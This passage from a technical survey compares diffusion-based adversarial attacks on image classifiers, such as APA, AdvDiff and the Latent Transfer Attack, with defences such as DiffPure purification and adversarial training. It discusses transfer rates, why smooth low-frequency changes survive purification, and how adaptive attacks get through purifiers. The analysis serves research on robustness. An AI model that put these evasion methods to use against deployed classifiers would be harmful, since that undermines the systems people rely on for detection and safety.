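This comparison is fairer than the one between NatADiff and ACA because all four attacks altered the same photographs and the average excludes the surrogate. Every version of APA beats ACA on success, LPIPS and SSIM. An attacker can choose the exact-gradient version, which transfers best, or the prompt version, which changes the photograph least. The comparison omits DiffAttack, which usually stays much closer to the photograph than ACA. It also includes no human ratings. The automatic aesthetic scores don't measure whether a picture looks unaltered, since APA's pictures scored higher than the untouched photographs.

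The component tests show where the success comes from. Every row includes the first stage.

| Second stage | Success against ResNet-50 | Average success against nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Basic latent attack | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| With pushes during denoising | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| With diffusion augmentation | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| With both | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| With both and the exact gradient | 99.7% | 88.0% |

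The basic version transfers less well than ACA, so protecting the photograph first doesn't by itself make an attack more successful, and probably makes it less successful. With the additions to the second stage and the exact gradient, the method transfers better than ACA. The table has no quality scores, so it doesn't show how the two additions affect closeness to the photograph. The exact gradient raised success by nearly 13 points and slightly improved LPIPS and SSIM, although that version also used 10 denoising steps instead of 50.

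The Latent Transfer Attack is a useful comparison with APA because it has no separate first stage and no denoising. Using the same surrogate, Shaar and colleagues reported 88.7% average transfer at an LPIPS of 0.235, almost the same as APA's best version. The two papers tested different classifiers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But both attacks average over random transformations, which may explain more of APA's transfer than its separation of the two aims does.

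To test directly whether separating the stages helps, the researchers replaced the first stage with a penalty in the attack's objective for changing the latent. As they increased the penalty's weight, SSIM improved and attack success fell. The two-stage version, APA, achieved a better combination of SSIM and success than this single-stage attack did at the weights they tried. They describe APA as closer to Pareto optimality, where neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse.

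APA still has a trade-off. Applying the extra guidance and augmentation in more of the final denoising steps raised attack success but made the pictures worse and the attack slower, so the researchers settled on ten steps.

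## Purification and adversarial training as defences

Many tests of these attacks use a classifier with no defence. An operator can defend it with purification, which cleans each image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged, or with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. Researchers developed both mainly against norm-bounded attacks.

### How DiffPure works

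DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the purifier that most of these papers test. It applies an ordinary diffusion model's noising formula to the incoming image and then denoises the result. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, write the noised version of an adversarial image $x+\delta$ as

$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t}}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t}}\,\epsilon$$

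The step $t$ lies partway through the noise schedule, so the noise only partly obscures the image. Too little noise leaves the perturbation $\delta$ in place, while too much removes details that the classifier needs, so the denoiser has to generate them.

For example, if $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the formula shrinks a change of eight brightness levels from 0.063 to 0.056. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, so it hides the change at any single pixel. But the perturbation is a fixed pattern over all 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour picture. Someone who knew the pattern could search for it in the noisy picture, where it would stand out by about 56 standard deviations.

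The noise therefore doesn't erase the perturbation, and the denoiser has to leave it out. Whether it does so depends on how plausible the change is under the diffusion model. Let $p$ be the model's density for clean pictures and $x_{\text{adv}} = x+\delta$. By Bayes' rule, averaged over the added noise,

$$\log\frac{p(x_{\text{adv}} \mid x_t)}{p(x \mid x_t)} = \log\frac{p(x_{\text{adv}})}{p(x)} + \frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\|\delta\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

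The last term is the evidence for the perturbation that remains in the noisy picture, about 1,550 in the example. The original is the better explanation only if the model's log-density for the adversarial image is lower than for the original by more than this amount. This condition is easy to meet for fine speckle, since the required difference averages less than 0.01 per pixel value.

Probability density matters in purification because the denoiser learned from it, although it is a poor guide to what people see. Speckle lowers an image's density, but a smooth change of colour or shape may hardly affect it. If the diffusion model assigns the altered image about the same density as the original, the denoiser will not tend to undo the change. An adversarial image sampled from noise may have no nearby original to restore.

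The purifier generates a new image that fits the noisy one, so its output is usually neither the original nor the adversarial image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond in different places and found that they rarely restored the original response and more often smoothed or redirected a perturbation.

### Which images survive DiffPure

Dai and colleagues put DiffPure in front of ResNet-50 and measured how many images still fooled it:

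| Attack | Success without a defence | Success under DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, limit 8/255 | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 28.9% |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 30.6% |
| Song's attack with a newer GAN | 96.8% | 40.1% |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 75.2% |

The paper describes no adaptation of any of these attacks to DiffPure, so the table shows which images survive a defence they weren't designed to evade. AutoAttack and DiffAttack started from images made by the same diffusion model that AdvDiff used, so a difference in image source shouldn't explain AdvDiff's lead over them.

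Using a diffusion model is evidently not enough to make an attack withstand defences, since AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack did worse than the GAN attack. Purification also defeated more than half of the targeted AdvDiff images, which fits Collins and colleagues' suspicion that AdvDiff's guidance often adds little more than a faint perturbation. The untargeted version keeps changing the image after the classifier gets it wrong, which probably makes its changes larger and harder to remove. Some images may also survive purification because their true class has changed. If an image of a burger has become an image of a banana, a purifier can't change it back.

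Targeted AdvDiff had a higher average success rate than AutoAttack across eight defences, 36.8% against 30.7%, but it didn't lead on all of them, and most of the difference came from DiffPure and one adversarially trained network. On the other six, the averages were 27.2% and 25.6%. Untargeted AdvDiff averaged 69% across all eight.

In 2026, Shaar and colleagues reported much higher success against DiffPure for the Latent Transfer Attack, which changes a photograph's latent without any denoising. The table compares it with P2FA, a pixel attack, and with DiffAttack, the earlier attack that succeeded most often against DiffPure in their tests.

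| Surrogate | P2FA | DiffAttack | Latent Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.9% | 35.5% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.0% | 44.8% | 73.1% |
| VGG-16 | 16.5% | 41.4% | 88.1% |

Shaar and colleagues claim gains of up to 34.3 points under purification. That figure is their attack's lead over the best earlier attack with VGG-16 as the surrogate, averaged over five defences, only three of which are purifiers. The other two are adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image. The attack does have an advantage against purification, since its lead under DiffPure alone was 28 points with either ResNet as the surrogate and 47 points with VGG-16.

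Shaar and colleagues didn't adapt this attack to DiffPure either, although its random resizings and crops favour changes that survive processing in general.

Its pictures are also more visibly altered than DiffAttack's, but the size of the change can't explain the whole result. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, P2FA had almost the same LPIPS but succeeded only a third as often under DiffPure. Shaar and colleagues attribute the difference to smooth, low-frequency changes, which a purifier can't easily separate from the picture's content. This explanation is consistent with the density argument.

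IDATA, which changes only low frequencies in the latent, gives similar evidence. Pan and colleagues made images with Mixer-B as the surrogate, again without adapting them to the purifier. DiffPure lowered IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points to 89.6%, DiffAttack's by 13.9 points to 69.2%, and that of DI-FGSM, a pixel attack, by 52.4 points to 47.6%.

DiffAttack's success rate under DiffPure is 30.6%, 35.5% or 69.2%, depending on the paper. The choice of classifier may explain part of the difference, since Mixer-B misclassified 17.5% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 7.3% for ResNet-50. The amount of noise may also have differed, so only rates from the same paper can be safely compared.

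### Attacks that include the purifier

An attacker who knows about the purifier can backpropagate through it, but this takes a lot of memory, as it does in attacks that differentiate through denoising. The purifier adds fresh noise on each run, so the attacker also has to average the gradient over many runs.

A common shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally but treats its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this approximation is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean picture almost unchanged, but fails for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean pictures. BPDA is therefore a weak attack on a diffusion purifier and can make the defence look stronger than it is.

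Better attacks have repeatedly lowered the estimates of DiffPure's robustness. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues originally reported 71.29% accuracy under attack, but a later evaluation found 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83% with a stronger adapted attack on 512 images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 16.8% from a test that removed the protection of randomness. That test is harsh, because an outside attacker can't normally know which noise the purifier will add.

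Diff-PGD runs a diffusion pass inside every gradient step, so it is well suited to attacking purifiers. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) used a version of it to attack ImageNet classifiers. With DiffPure as the defence, Swin-B was 45.1% accurate and ConvNeXt 42.9%. With the paper's own purifier, which takes 0.1 seconds per image, they were 53.9% and 49.1% accurate.

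An attack adapted to DiffPure can get through it about half the time, even if it changes only pixels. AutoAttack's 22.2% success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a pixel attack could achieve when the attacker knows about the defence. The results for AdvDiff and the Latent Transfer Attack, which were not adapted to DiffPure, are probably underestimates too.

### A purifier for both kinds of attack, and detection

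The 2025 purifier by Dai, Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AdvDiff, is meant to stop both norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks. It first blurs each colour channel slightly to weaken fine detail. Then a diffusion model trained for super-resolution (turning coarse images into sharp ones) redraws the detail. Neither step needs a gradient, and the purifier is on average 44 times as fast as earlier diffusion purifiers.

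The method assumes that adversarial images of both kinds lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, so that small pixel changes can send them back. AutoAttack's images support this. About 38% of them stopped working when the researchers merely converted them to ordinary image values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Blurring alone raised accuracy to 55.85%. (Some recorded attack successes would therefore disappear when the attacker saved the file.)

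Dai, Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier purifiers against unrestricted attacks as well. But the assumption seems less suited to the Latent Transfer Attack, whose changes are already smooth. A slight blur should leave most of them in place, and the super-resolution model would then reproduce them as part of the scene.

An operator could instead try to reject diffusion-made images before classifying them. Some detectors reconstruct an image with a diffusion model and examine the result. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that tiny perturbations could disrupt the reconstruction and defeat these detectors when the attacker had access to the detector's gradients. Neither adversarial training nor diffusion purification solved the problem. The study concerned generated images in general, but an attacker could add such a perturbation to an adversarial image, provided that the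 image still fooled the classifier.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training picture, an attack such as PGD looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss most. The training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked picture. Training takes several times as much computation because it runs an attack at every step, and the network usually loses some accuracy on clean pictures.

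Adversarial training trains a network to give correct answers only within distance $\varepsilon$ of a training picture, and an unrestricted attack can produce images beyond that distance. In Dai and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut PGD's success rate against a small network from 99.8% to 25.6%, but cut that of the unrestricted attack AdvDiff only from 94.2% to 88.6%.

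The pattern also appears in the 2026 transfer tests by Pan and colleagues, who made adversarial images with Mixer-B and tested them on an ordinary Inception-v3 and three adversarially trained versions of it. The pixel attack DI-FGSM fooled the ordinary network 38.3% of the time and the adversarially trained versions 31% to 35% of the time. IDATA's success rate was higher against the adversarially trained versions, at 64% to 66%, than against the ordinary network, at 60.6%.

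Shaar and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their seven comparison attacks had average success rates between 51% and 83% on undefended classifiers, but all scored between 40.9% and 46.5% against adversarial training. This narrow range suggests that the defended network gets many of these photographs wrong even without an attack. The Latent Transfer Attack reached 57.6%, so it caused additional errors, but probably in far fewer than 57.6% of the photographs.

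### Why two tests of DiffAttack disagree

Dai and colleagues measured a 88.4% success rate for DiffAttack against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, while *SCOOTER* measured 45.2% against another adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both used the attack's default settings, so a difference in attack strength is unlikely to explain the gap.

Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. *SCOOTER* used one by Hadi Salman and colleagues, which a public leaderboard ranks as the most robust ResNet-50 against changes of up to 4/255. Dai and colleagues say only that theirs was trained with PGD. However, two PGD-trained networks needn't differ greatly in robustness. In the AdvDiffuser paper, Chen and colleagues give Salman's ResNet-50 an accuracy of 34.9% under the best known attack within the 4/255 limit, and another PGD-trained ResNet-50 an accuracy of 29.2%.

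The two studies differed more in their starting images. *SCOOTER* used only photographs that its network classified correctly with high confidence. Dai and colleagues started from generated images, some of which their network may have misclassified before the attack.

AutoAttack puts a rough ceiling on this background error. It started from the same kind of generated pictures, and the network got 56.2% of the results wrong. If all of those errors would have happened anyway, DiffAttack would still have caused errors in a large share of the remaining pictures:

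$$\frac{0.884 - 0.562}{1 - 0.562} \approx 74\%$$

The background error would have to be about 79% to bring that share down to *SCOOTER*'s 45.2%, so background errors can't account for the whole gap. The rest probably comes from differences between the networks and from *SCOOTER*'s choice of high-confidence photographs. Running DiffAttack on both networks with both sets of photographs would separate these causes.

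Results also vary widely between attacks on a single network. AdvDiffuser fooled the Salman ResNet-50 almost every time, while AdvPP rarely fooled what appears to be the same network.

### Training on generated adversarial images

If training on bounded noise doesn't protect against these attacks, one could instead train on the images they produce. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a more general version, training on several types of attack together or on whichever is worst for each image.

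Chen and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from AdvDiffuser: one on altered photographs, one on newly generated pictures and one on both. The table compares their accuracy with that of a network trained on noise within an $L_2$ limit.

| Test | Altered photographs | New pictures | Both | Bounded noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| $L_\infty$ noise, 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 33.4% |
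| $L_2$ noise, limit 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 38.6% |
| JPEG-based attack | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Recolouring | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Perceptual attack | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| Warping | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The perceptual attack limits a distance like LPIPS instead of the pixel change. It defeated the noise-trained network completely, while the network trained on altered photographs kept 35.6% accuracy, a substantial gain given that neither network was trained on this attack. However, training on altered photographs lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8.4 points and removed most of the resistance to bounded noise.

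Chen and colleagues say their networks gained some robustness against every type of attack, but some of the gains are tiny. The network trained on altered photographs was only 1.5% accurate under warping. It barely beat the noise-trained network on recolouring and did worse on the JPEG-based attack. Training on new pictures gave better protection against noise and JPEG-based changes, but clean accuracy fell to 61.2%. Training on both kinds of picture didn't combine their advantages.

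The table has no test against AdvDiffuser itself. Dai and colleagues ran the equivalent test for AdvDiff on handwritten digits, retraining a ResNet-18 with 1,000 AdvDiff images per class. This raised its accuracy under AdvDiff from 7.9% to 32.0%, compared with 13.5% for a network trained on PGD images, without reducing its accuracy on clean digits. Against PGD, the AdvDiff-trained network was 16.8% accurate, compared with 79.2% for the PGD-trained network.

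Dai and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the endless supply of starting noise, which means AdvDiff can always make digits unlike those in the training set. Label flips also lower the score, because a network that correctly reads a flipped digit is counted as wrong. But people found flips in only about 10% of AdvDiff's digits, so most of the remaining errors were probably real failures of the retrained network.
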